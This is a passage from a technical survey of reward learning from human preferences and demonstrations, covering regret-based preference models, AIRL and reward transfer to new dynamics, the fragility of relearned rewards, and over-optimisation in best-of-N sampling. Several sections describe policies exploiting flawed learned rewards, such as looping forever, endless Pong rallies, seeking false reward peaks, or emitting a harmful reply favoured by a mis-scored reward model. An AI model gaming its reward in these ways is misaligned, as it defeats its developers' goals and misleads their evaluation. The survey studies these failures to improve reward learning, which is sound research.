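If people judge by regret and the developer assumes they judge by partial return, the developer will learn the wrong quantity without any sign of it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that both models add up a number for each step and put the difference between the totals into the same formula. The learner finds the numbers that best explain people's answers, and these are advantages if the answers were based on advantages.

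On the small map before the detour, suppose people compare the step from S to L1 with the step from S to R1. Both cost 1, but people who know the map will prefer the step to L1 with 73% probability, because its regret is lower by 1. The learner therefore scores going left 1 higher than going right. If people compare the step from L1 to the goal with the step from R1 to R2, they are equally likely to choose either, because each is the best move from its position, and the learner gives them the same score. The resulting table, up to an added constant, has 0 for every move except going right from S, which has −1. The developer stores this table as the reward model.

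Knox and colleagues prove that the mistake is harmless if the environment stays the same and the best action in every state scores exactly 0. The total score from any state then can't exceed 0, so the machine can't gain by accepting a worse score now for a better one later, and the best policy is to take the highest-scoring action each time. This holds for any discount factor. Training can even be faster, because the score already reflects an action's consequences (it is an extreme case of potential shaping).

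A learned advantage function only approximates this condition. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't detect a constant added to every score. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the machine can drive in circles. A lap returns it to where it started, so the true advantages along the lap average −1 per step. If the learned scores are all 1.5 too high, each lap has a positive total, and the machine gets the highest total by never reaching the goal. If the scores are too low, any ending, even a bad one, may give it a higher total than continuing.

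Knox and colleagues measured how often such errors matter in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid maps. In each run, they compared a policy trained on the learned advantages as if they were rewards with a policy that took the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the researchers had correctly predicted which would do better from the highest total advantage available for going in a loop. Adding segments that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, moved the highest advantages closer to 0 but not all the way.

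This may explain why the standard method works so well despite a doubtful assumption about people. But the proof and these runs cover only machines that stay in the environment where the comparisons were made. On the map with the detour, a machine retrained on the stored table goes left and takes six steps. Training has succeeded in finding the route with the highest possible score, so the developer would see no sign of a problem in the training results.

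In that case the separate reward model contains no more information about the task than a policy does. The developer could skip the second stage of training and act on the learned advantages directly, which Knox and colleagues consider simpler and preferable. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) goes further and removes the advantage function altogether. In a version of reinforcement learning that rewards some randomness in the policy, the advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the best policy. One can therefore substitute this logarithm into the regret model and fit the policy to the comparisons in one step:

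$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\text{logistic}\Big(\alpha\sum_{\sigma_1}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\alpha\sum_{\sigma_2}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much randomness the method rewards, and the formula leaves out discounting.

### Whether the right model of people restores transfer

A developer who suspects that people judge by regret can fit a reward function using the regret model. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, this method finds a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They show that the partial-return model can't guarantee this. For example, suppose a gamble gives a reward of 11 or −10 with equal probability, and the safe alternative gives 0. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the larger reward were 9. People who always prefer the higher partial return rank the three outcomes in the same order either way,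 so the developer can't tell from their answers whether the larger reward is 11 or 9.

The guarantee covers only the environment in which people made the comparisons. Suppose one reward function gives −1 for going right from S and 0 for everything else, and another gives −1 for every step. On the original map, the two have the same advantages, so under the regret model they predict the same answers. No number of comparisons on that map could separate them, but only one handles the detour correctly. Asking people to compare complete routes from S doesn't help either, because the difference in return between the routes is 1 under both functions.

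Restricting the form of the reward function can separate them. If the developer allows only a fixed penalty for each type of road, the function can't represent the fact that left is better at S. Knox and colleagues' delivery game similarly restricted the reward to a weighted sum of given features. They took the rewards learned from people's answers and tested them on 100 other maps with the same true reward. The regret-based rewards did somewhat better for some sizes of training set, but the differences were not statistically significant ($p>0.2$). This is the most direct test of reuse in their work, and it doesn't show that a better model of people makes a reward more transferable. They also note that a reward function with a separate feature for every possible transition could represent any reward, but would not generalise to other tasks.

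Marklund and Van Roy object that regret also requires people to have correct beliefs about the environment. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. The person therefore prefers a step to the left, and a learner that knows the true map will infer that something valuable is at the left edge.

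Their alternative is the bootstrapped return, $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{\text{end}})$, where $V$ is the person's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together, then keeps $r$ and discards $V$, which holds the mistaken belief about the grid. On the small map, this model predicts that people will prefer the step from L1 to the goal over the step from R1 to R2, because the first finishes the task. The regret model predicts a tie. If people judge this way, comparisons between segments with different starting points can therefore reveal the penalty for a step.

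In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, Marklund and Van Roy recovered the same reward from two artificial people who shared a goal but disagreed about whether the robot could pass through walls. They needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The artificial people were designed to follow the bootstrapped model, so the simulation doesn't show whether real people do. Knox and colleagues had tried a similar model, with optimal values for $V$, on their human data, and the regret model did at least as well at every size of training set. *SP3O* (2026) proposes another model, in which people need to understand only what would happen under the policy they are evaluating.

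### Training people to judge by reward

A developer could try to make people's answers fit the preference model instead of finding a better model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this in the delivery game. They showed 39 subjects each segment's partial return and 43 others its regret, while 42 saw neither. Both displays moved people's answers towards the corresponding model. A developer couldn't do this in practice, because computing either number requires the true reward.

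Training people is more realistic. Groups of ten subjects learned to calculate either partial return or regret, and their answers in the same game then followed that quantity more closely. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues moved trained subjects to a new game, training in partial return still had an effect but training in regret did not, perhaps because regret is more tiring to work out. This is promising for anyone who wants a reusable reward, because the standard method can learn rewards from judgements based on partial return. But in the original game, the rewards learned from the answers of people trained in partial return performed comparatively poorly, so closer agreement with the preference model did not by itself produce a better reward function.

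### Single replies and conversations

Most reward models for language models learn from comparisons of single replies to the same prompt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that this largely removes the difference between the models of preference, because each segment is one step long and the developer doesn't count anything after it. Knox and colleagues argue that the reward model's scores are better understood as advantages than as rewards. The developer trains the language model to give the highest-scoring reply to each prompt, as one would with an advantage function. Treating the scores as rewards requires the extra assumption that later turns of the conversation count for nothing.

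The distinction matters in practice again if a developer wants to add up the scores over a whole conversation or use them in a different kind of conversation. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by how they expect it to continue. They may judge a reply in the middle of a conversation the same way. If people favour a clarifying question because they expect the user to answer it, a reward model trained on their choices would probably still score such questions highly in an automated system with no user to answer them.

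## When a learned reward transfers to new dynamics

Behaviour and people's judgements of it both depend on the reward and the dynamics. If a learner fails to separate the two, the learned reward partly reflects the old dynamics, which leads to the wrong behaviour in a new environment. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where the data are an expert's demonstrations, but many of their findings also apply to learning from comparisons.

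### Why one environment leaves the reward open

Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The machine now also earns the discounted potential of each state it enters and pays the potential of each state it leaves. Along a trajectory, almost all of these extra terms cancel, because the machine pays back on leaving a state what it earned on entering it:

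$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{h+1})-\Phi(s_h)\big]=\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the task continues indefinitely and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term with $s_H$ goes to zero. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and it is the same for every trajectory that starts in $s_0$. These trajectories therefore keep their order, and the best policy stays the same under any dynamics. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, and also proved that no other kind of addition to the reward guarantees it when the dynamics are unknown.

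More demonstrations in the same environment can't distinguish between shaped versions of a reward, because every version leads to the expert's policy. Comparisons can distinguish between them if people judge segments by partial return, because the potentials of the states where two segments end affect the difference between their returns. If people judge by regret, comparisons can't distinguish between them either, because shaping leaves every advantage unchanged.

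### A reward that contains the old dynamics

Shaping does no harm if the reward function takes the next state as an input, because the potential then comes from the state the machine actually reaches. Many reward functions take only the state and the action. A function of this kind can absorb only the potential that the action led to on average under the old dynamics:

$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_{\text{old}}(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

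*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) illustrates the problem with a three-state example. A machine moves back and forth between a hub S and two rooms, A and B. In the hub, action $a$ leads to room A and action $b$ leads to room B. The reward is 0 for the trip out, 1 for the trip back from A, and −1 for the trip back from B. The best policy is to always choose $a$.

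With potentials of 0 for the hub, 1 for A and −1 for B, and no discounting, the shaped reward is 1 for choosing $a$, −1 for choosing $b$ and 0 for both trips back. It leads to the same policy but gives the reward a step earlier. If someone then swaps the two corridors, so that $a$ leads to B, a machine retrained on the original reward switches to $b$. A machine retrained on the shaped reward still chooses $a$, because the stored table still assigns 1 to that action, and it loses 1 on every round trip as measured by the original reward.

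An advantage function mistaken for a reward fails for the same reason, with the best expected return from each state as its potential.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to keep shaping out of the stored reward. The algorithm trains a policy to behave like the expert, together with a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert and not from the policy:

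$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s')+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

In each round, the algorithm runs the policy, adjusts $f$ so that the discriminator makes fewer mistakes, and trains the policy on the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which equals $f-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The policy therefore gets more reward for steps that look like the expert's. If training succeeds, the policy matches the expert, $D$ is ½ everywhere, and $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's probabilities. Fu and colleagues reward some randomness in the policy, so this logarithm is the expert's advantage, as in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. The advantage depends on the dynamics, so an unrestricted $f$ stored as the reward would include the old dynamics.

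AIRL therefore splits $f$ into two learned functions:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The function $g$ is the reward. It takes only the state as input, so it cannot encode where each action leads. The function $h$ accounts for the shaping. If each action's outcome is certain and the true reward depends only on the state, the advantage is $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. This has the same form, so $g$ can match the true reward and $h$ can match the value. The developer keeps $g$ and discards $h$, much as Marklund and Van Roy's method discards the person's estimate of what will follow.

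Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ then equals the true reward up to a constant, provided that the expert is optimal and training reaches its optimum. Their proof also requires the dynamics to connect every pair of states through a link or a chain of links, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in a single step. The hub and its rooms fail this condition. A step from the hub can lead to A or B, which links the rooms, but a step from a room leads only to the hub, so the hub is linked to neither room. Adding 5 to the reward for every visit to the hub would lead to the same behaviour, since the machine is there every second step anyway. Once the machine can wait in the hub, that reward would keep it there permanently.

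The assumption that each action has a certain outcome also matters. Fu and colleagues state a more general theorem that allows random outcomes, but their proof treats states as having equal potentials when only the averages need to be equal. Take three linked cells, X, Y and Z, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0 that depend only on the cell. From any cell, one action leads to Y and the other leads to X or Z with equal probability. A machine that wants the higher reward goes to Y. If the rewards are instead 0, −1 and −4, going to Y brings −1 and the other action brings −2 on average, so the machine makes the same choice by the same margin. No demonstration under these dynamics could therefore distinguish the two rewards. If the random action later always leads to X, a machine using the second reward will go to X, while one using the true reward will still go to Y.

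### Altered mazes and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random problems with 16 states. The version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward up to a constant, while a version whose reward also depended on the action learned a shaped reward. They then ran two larger tests of transfer. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze where the way round the wall was on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Arnob (2020) explains in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they disabled the legs by changing a setting that converts commands into torque, lowering it from 150 to 1.

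The demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward. For each learned reward, the researchers trained a new policy in the altered environment. They also ran a policy there, unchanged, that had been learned with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which copies the expert without producing a usable reward. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial design that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

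| What the researchers carried over | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL reward on states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward on states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy, unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

AIRL's state-only reward did almost as well as the true reward in the maze. The disabled ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations, but it scored only about 41% of what it scored with the true reward. These are much stronger results for reuse than the temporary head start that Jain and colleagues measured.

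The other learned rewards failed, however. In the maze, a new policy trained on the AIRL reward on states and actions did slightly worse than the copied policy. That reward favoured the old route, which the wall now blocked. GAN-GCL performed badly even in the original tasks, so we can infer little about transfer from its scores. The table also doesn't show how well the copied policy would have done with further training in the altered environment, since it received no training there.

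Restricting the reward to states lowers AIRL's scores in the original environment. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running animal, the AIRL policy scored 1,839.8 with a reward on states and actions and 891.9 with a reward on states only, compared with 1,642.8 for GAIL. On the intact ant, the two AIRL scores were closer, at 1,238.6 and 1,089.3. Arnob points out that the version of AIRL that imitates best is not the version that transfers, and proposes a variant designed to do both with one form of reward.

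Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, object that many true rewards aren't state-only. A reward for saving energy, for example, depends on the commands a robot sends to its motors. Their method keeps the action as an input but encodes it so that the code contains as little information as possible about the next state. Luo and colleagues identify a second weakness of adversarial training. The discriminator learns to distinguish the expert from the current policy, and by the end it may no longer recognise the poor policies of the first rounds. A policy trained from scratch starts out poor, so it may receive misleading rewards even when the dynamics haven't changed. They therefore average discriminators from different stages of training.

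### The argument from random matrices

Later researchers found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly in some settings, and blamed either the condition on linked states or gaps in the proof. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, disagree with that diagnosis. They replace the condition on linked states with one on the matrix $\mathbf{P}$ of transition probabilities under the best policy:

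$$\operatorname{rank}(\mathbf{P}-I)=|\mathcal S|-1$$

Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $I$ is the identity matrix. The condition fails if the best policy divides the states into two or more regions, each of which the machine never leaves once it enters.

A developer usually can't check this condition, because $\mathbf{P}$ is unknown. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat $\mathbf{P}$ as random, with each row drawn uniformly from all probability distributions. They show that as the number of states grows, $\mathbf{P}-I$ has exactly one zero singular value and the others are within a distance of order $|\mathcal S|^{-1/4}$ of 1. Because the rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, the condition holds with high probability, and by a wide margin, in large environments. They obtain similar results when the developer knows where some obstacles are.

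Zhang and colleagues conclude that the design of AIRL is sound and that unstable training causes the poor transfer. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that trains only on data from the current policy, because it is more stable. They then recommend training the new policy with an algorithm that reuses older data, because it needs fewer trials. They report that this combination improves transfer significantly.

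The advice on training may well be useful, but the argument from random matrices only weakly supports AIRL. In a matrix drawn this way, every state has some chance of leading to every other in one step, so the states can't form separate regions. A robot arm, by contrast, can move only to nearby positions in one step. The condition also isn't enough when outcomes are random. The cells X, Y and Z satisfy it, since the matrix has rank 2 for three states, but they still allow a state-only reward that fails under new dynamics.

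### Demonstrations from two environments

A developer can collect demonstrations in more than one environment instead of restricting the form of the reward. If one expert demonstrates at the hub before the corridors are swapped and another does so afterwards, the shaped reward that favours action $a$ no longer fits the demonstrations, because the second expert chooses $b$.

Rolland and colleagues (2022) worked out when two such experts are enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe their result as a condition on two sets of dynamics, $P^0$ and $P^1$:

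$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E-\gamma P^0,\ \ E-\gamma P^1\,\big]=2|\mathcal S|-1$$

The matrix $E$ copies each state's potential to all the actions available there, and $\gamma P$ gives the expected discounted potential of the next state. The columns of $E-\gamma P^0$ therefore generate every shaping term that a reward learned from the first expert could contain, and the columns of $E-\gamma P^1$ do the same for the second. Learning from both experts leaves an error possible only if both sets of columns can generate it. Adding a constant to every reward is always such an error, so the rank can't reach $2|\mathcal S|$. If the condition holds, no other error is possible, and the developer knows the reward up to a constant.

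The hub fails this condition as well. The two experts agree that A is better than B, but the machine still visits the hub every second step in both environments, so neither expert's behavior shows how good the hub is compared with the rooms. Swapping the corridors doesn't create the kind of difference between environments that the condition requires.

Rolland and colleagues assume that the developer knows exactly how often each expert would choose each action. In practice, the developer can only estimate this from a finite number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how much the difference matters using an environment with two states, 0 and 1, where the true reward is 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. Under the first dynamics, the machine goes to state 0 with 75% probability, whatever it does. Under the second, the only choice that has any effect is one action in state 0, which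 raises the chance of staying there by a small amount $\beta$.

An expert chooses almost at random when its actions make little difference. A reward with the opposite sign then predicts almost the same behaviour, so it fits the demonstrations nearly as well as the true reward, even though the rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero. If the machine moves to an environment where it can choose to stay in state 1, the reversed reward gives it an incentive to leave.

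Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the two environments are. They treat the shaping terms of each environment as a flat surface in a space of many dimensions and measure the angles between the two surfaces. The smallest angle is always zero, because the surfaces share the constants. The second smallest, $\theta_2$, determines how well the reward transfers. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, a policy trained on that reward under any dynamics loses at most

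$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the environment and on how random the experts' policies are. When $\theta_2$ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound. In the two-state example, $\theta_2$ shrinks with $\beta$, which is why the reversed reward remains plausible.

The guarantee covers all dynamics, but it is far from practical use. For the standard measure of randomness, the bound contains the factor $\exp\!\big(2R/((1-\gamma)\tau)\big)$, where $R$ is the largest reward and $\tau$ sets how strongly the experts favour randomness. With $R=1$, $\tau=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and say the bound describes the worst case.

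The researchers also tested the idea on a grid with wind. One expert demonstrated in a north wind and the other in an east wind, and each gave between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. The researchers then used the learned reward to train policies in a south wind, and on a calm grid where they had changed the direction in which each action moved the machine. Stronger winds increased the angle between the two experts' environments, and transfer to both new grids improved.

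For a single expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a weaker result. One part of the possible loss shrinks as the learned reward fits the expert better. The other part grows with the largest angle between the old and new dynamics, and more data from the old environment cannot reduce it. A learned reward therefore transfers to dynamics that are similar enough to the old ones. This supports Arora and Doshi's claim about slight changes in the environment, at least the part about the reward.

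### Choosing where to demonstrate

Demonstrations are expensive, and changing the environment often costs a developer less than hiring the expert for longer. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration. It first goes through a fixed set of environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it picks the environment that would reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward that affect behaviour in at least one environment in the set.

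Their guarantee applies to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and it assumes that the developer knows how random the expert's choices are. After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the largest loss in any environment in the set is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{n\,m}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the set can reveal, and $d_\star$ measures how noisy the evidence is. Twice as many demonstrations halve the bound. The number of environments affects only the length of the opening phase, whereas the corresponding bound for visiting them all in turn grows with that number.

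For an environment outside the set, the guarantee has a second term, which depends on aspects of the reward that matter there but can't be learned from any environment in the set. To reduce this term, the developer has to add different environments, because more demonstrations don't affect it.

Villin and colleagues measured the reduction in demonstrations on sets of 100 random mazes with 49 positions each. When the learner actively chose mazes from the first round, it needed 20 demonstrations to perform as well as it did with 100 when it visited the mazes in turn. The method with the opening phase, which is the one the guarantee covers, caught up after about 60. The learner often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that no reachable position is better than another.

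In a further experiment, Villin and colleagues compared learned rewards with copied policies. They generated sets of ten environments with 20 states and five actions, collected 100 demonstrations for each method, and tested the learned rewards and policies under 1,000 dynamics not seen in training. In one type of set, the environments all differed from each other by about the same amount, while in the other type the differences were uneven. They used each learned reward to derive a new policy for every test environment, but ran each copied policy unchanged. The numbers are the largest loss multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

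| What the method learned, and where | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen actively | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, opening phase and then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, all environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Copied policy, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

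With demonstrations from only one environment, the copied policy did better than the learned reward in both types of set, even though the reward was used to train a new policy in every test environment. Optimising a partly wrong reward again gave worse results than keeping the old behaviour. With demonstrations from several environments, the learned rewards did better than the copied policies, especially in the uneven sets, where copying from several environments was no better than copying from one. When Villin and colleagues made the environments equivalent, so that a reward learned in one transferred perfectly to the others, all the methods performed about equally well on the set.

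These are small simulated problems with optimal experts, and none of the theorems covers human comparisons. The results still qualify the first premise, that reward can be separated from the dynamics. A developer can separate the two with demonstrations from sufficiently different environments, or with a justified restriction on the form of the reward. A reward function learned without either may depend on the old dynamics, as a policy does. If all the data about carrying glasses come from one arm in one kitchen, the learned reward may still work after a joint wears out, but a developer has no reason to expect this just because it is a reward function.

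## Training new policies on a learned reward

A new policy trained on a learned reward can perform badly even if the environment hasn't changed. Reusing the reward also assumes that it is good enough to optimise again, perhaps with a larger policy or a better algorithm. Most demonstrations of reward learning don't test this assumption, because the researchers report only the performance of a policy trained alongside the reward.

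Christiano and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem when they trained Atari players and simulated robots from comparisons of short clips. Normally they collected comparisons throughout training, so the reward model kept learning from the policy's latest behaviour. As a check, they also collected all the comparisons at the start and kept the reward model fixed, and the policies did badly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of what good play involves from the early clips, and the policy maximised that part.

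### Fresh policies on finished reward models

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this systematically in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. Ibarz and colleagues had run a similar test on Atari games in 2018 but described it in only half a page. McKinney and colleagues first trained one policy, the sampler, together with the reward model in the usual way. They then froze the reward model, trained a new policy, the relearner, on it from a random start, and measured both policies by the true reward. Artificial labellers chose between clips with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the true reward. The preference model was therefore correct by design, and the labellers could not have been judging by regret or anything else.

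The first task was Half-Cheetah, where the true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. The reward model was a small neural network that learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds. McKinney and colleagues varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, so that its total training ranged from one million to eight million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five relearners on each model.

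As the sampler trained longer, it ran better but the relearners did worse. A developer who chose among these reward models by watching their accompanying policies would therefore have tended to choose the wrong one for reuse.

The likely reason is the mix of clips being compared. With eight million steps, the sampler soon ran well, so nearly all the comparisons were between two clips of good running. With one million, the clips ranged more evenly from poor to good. A new policy starts by flailing, and a reward model trained on hardly any flailing may give it misleading rewards. Luo and colleagues warned of the same problem in adversarial training. McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, since they didn't vary the clips independently of the sampler's training. The same could happen with the glass of water. Once the arm has learned to keep the glass level, almost all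 the new comparisons are between level carries, and few of them help train the reward model to score a glass tilted halfway.

Their second task shows a different fault. A wall with a gap two cells wide divides a 20-by-20 grid across the middle, and the machine earns reward for staying in the inside half. The reward model learned from 2,500 comparisons. The researchers then directly calculated the best policy for the learned reward, allowing a little randomness, so that training difficulties couldn't explain a bad result. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned a true return near zero.

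The samplers had spent most of their time inside, so the comparisons contained little about the outside half. The network's output there was close to arbitrary, and in some runs it gave an outside cell a higher reward than any inside cell. The best policy under that reward is to walk through the gap and stay in that cell.

Averaging five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons, removed these failures. Every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers performed about as well as before. The networks give similar rewards where they have data, but their false peaks are unlikely to fall in the same cell. If their errors outside the data were independent and equally large, averaging five networks would reduce the typical error to about 45% of that for a single network.

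While the reward model is still learning, the procedure can correct such peaks. If the sampler moves to a wrongly rewarded cell, the next clips show it there, the labeller rejects them, and the reward falls. Once the reward model is frozen, this correction stops. The labeller compared clips from one policy as it improved, and a new policy goes to places that the first had stopped visiting or never reached. McKinney and colleagues therefore argue that if a reward can't train a new policy, the method that produced it is at most a way of learning a policy, with the reward as a helpful intermediate step.

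Relearning doesn't always fail. In a simpler room of 10 by 10 cells with a reward in one corner, relearners did slightly better than their samplers, and longer sampler training didn't hurt them. Yet the learned rewards moved further from the true one after about 400,000 steps, as measured by a distance that ignores shaping and scale. All of these tasks are small, and McKinney and colleagues warn that the remedies that worked here may not work on larger ones. They recommend that researchers who publish a method for learning rewards also retrain policies from scratch on the rewards it produces.

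### Low error and high regret

A developer would prefer to know in advance whether a reward model is safe to optimise, and the obvious evidence is its error on test data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out what this evidence can guarantee. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\hat R$ for the learned one, and $D$ for the distribution of states and actions in the data. The learned reward has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ if

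$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\max R-\min R}\right]\le\varepsilon$$

With $J(\pi)$ for the expected true return of a policy, the regret is

$$\text{Reg}(\pi)=\frac{\max J-J(\pi)}{\max J-\min J}$$

so the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. The data distribution is safe, for a given $\varepsilon$ and a tolerable regret $L$, if every reward function with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ leads to a policy with a regret below $L$.

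Fluri and colleagues prove two results that seem to pull in opposite directions:

- If $D$ gives every action in every state some probability, then for any $L>0$ there is an $\varepsilon>0$ small enough to make $D$ safe.
- For any fixed $\varepsilon$, $D$ is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least $L$ and the states and actions it visits have a total probability below $\varepsilon$ under $D$.

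The first result can be illustrated with a single prompt and rewards from 0 to 1. If the trained policy has regret $L$, it must choose a reply whose true reward is at least $L$ below the best. The learned reward ranks that reply at least as high as the best one, so its errors on the two replies add up to at least $L$. If every reply has a probability of at least $D_{\min}$ in the data, the average error is at least $L\cdot D_{\min}$. An average error below $L\cdot D_{\min}$ therefore guarantees regret below $L$. But with a million possible replies, $D_{\min}$ is at most one in a million, so guaranteeing regret below 0.1 this way requires an average error below one ten-millionth. Language models have far more possible replies, so they would need an even smaller error.

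The second result holds because a learned reward can be correct everywhere except on the steps that the bad policy takes, and give those steps the highest reward. The data rarely contain these steps, so the error stays below $\varepsilon$ even though the bad policy is optimal under the learned reward. Collecting different data doesn't always help. If there are more than $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies with no steps in common, then under any data distribution, the steps of at least one of them have a total probability below $\varepsilon$. In a blog post about the paper, Lukas Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. It could give a harmful answer in many styles, such as with every space replaced by a cat emoji, and the data can't cover each style well.

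Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy, the share of test pairs that it ranks correctly, but a policy trained on a highly accurate reward model can still have high regret. Suppose a language model has 200 possible replies to a prompt and gives them equally often, and their true rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The reward model scores 199 replies correctly but scores the worst one just above the best. It misranks only the 199 pairs that include the worst reply, out of 19,900, so it is 99% accurate, and its average error is about 0.5%. A policy that maximises this learned reward gives the worst reply every time, so its regret is 1.

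RLHF usually includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy, typically the language model before this stage of training. The best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\hat R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Fluri and colleagues prove that the problem remains if, for every prompt, the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give some bad reply. For example, suppose it gives a harmful reply with a probability of one in a million. If the learned reward for that reply is $13.8\beta$ higher than for all the others, the new policy gives it half the time. Yet only about two in a million comparisons between the reference policy's replies would include it, so the mistake barely affects the test error.

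These are worst-case results. One bad reward function is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely a developer is to end up with it. Lukas Fluri acknowledges that neural networks often do better than the worst case, but the false peaks in the grid experiment show that ordinary training can produce this kind of reward function, at least in a small problem. For premise 2, this means that a low test error alone can't show that a reward is fit for a new policy.

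### Choosing the best of several replies

The dynamics of a single reply are trivial, so for language models reuse means new prompts, another language or another language model.

The mildest form of reuse is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes $N$ replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This doesn't train a new policy, but it produces better replies than the language model normally gives, and a larger $N$ optimises the reward harder. The results for the reward model that misplaced one reply in 200 would be as follows.

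| Replies sampled | Chance that the misplaced reply is among them | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.79 |
| 16 | 8% | 0.87 |
| 64 | 27% | 0.72 |
| 256 | 72% | 0.28 |

The same reward model is very useful with 16 samples and harmful with 256. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised those. To measure optimisation they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original language model,

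$$K=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

which is the average, over the new policy's replies, of how much more probable each reply has become on a logarithmic scale. For best-of-N sampling it is at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 for 16 replies and 4.5 for 256. The gold reward first rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt K$ and then, beyond some point, stalled or fell.

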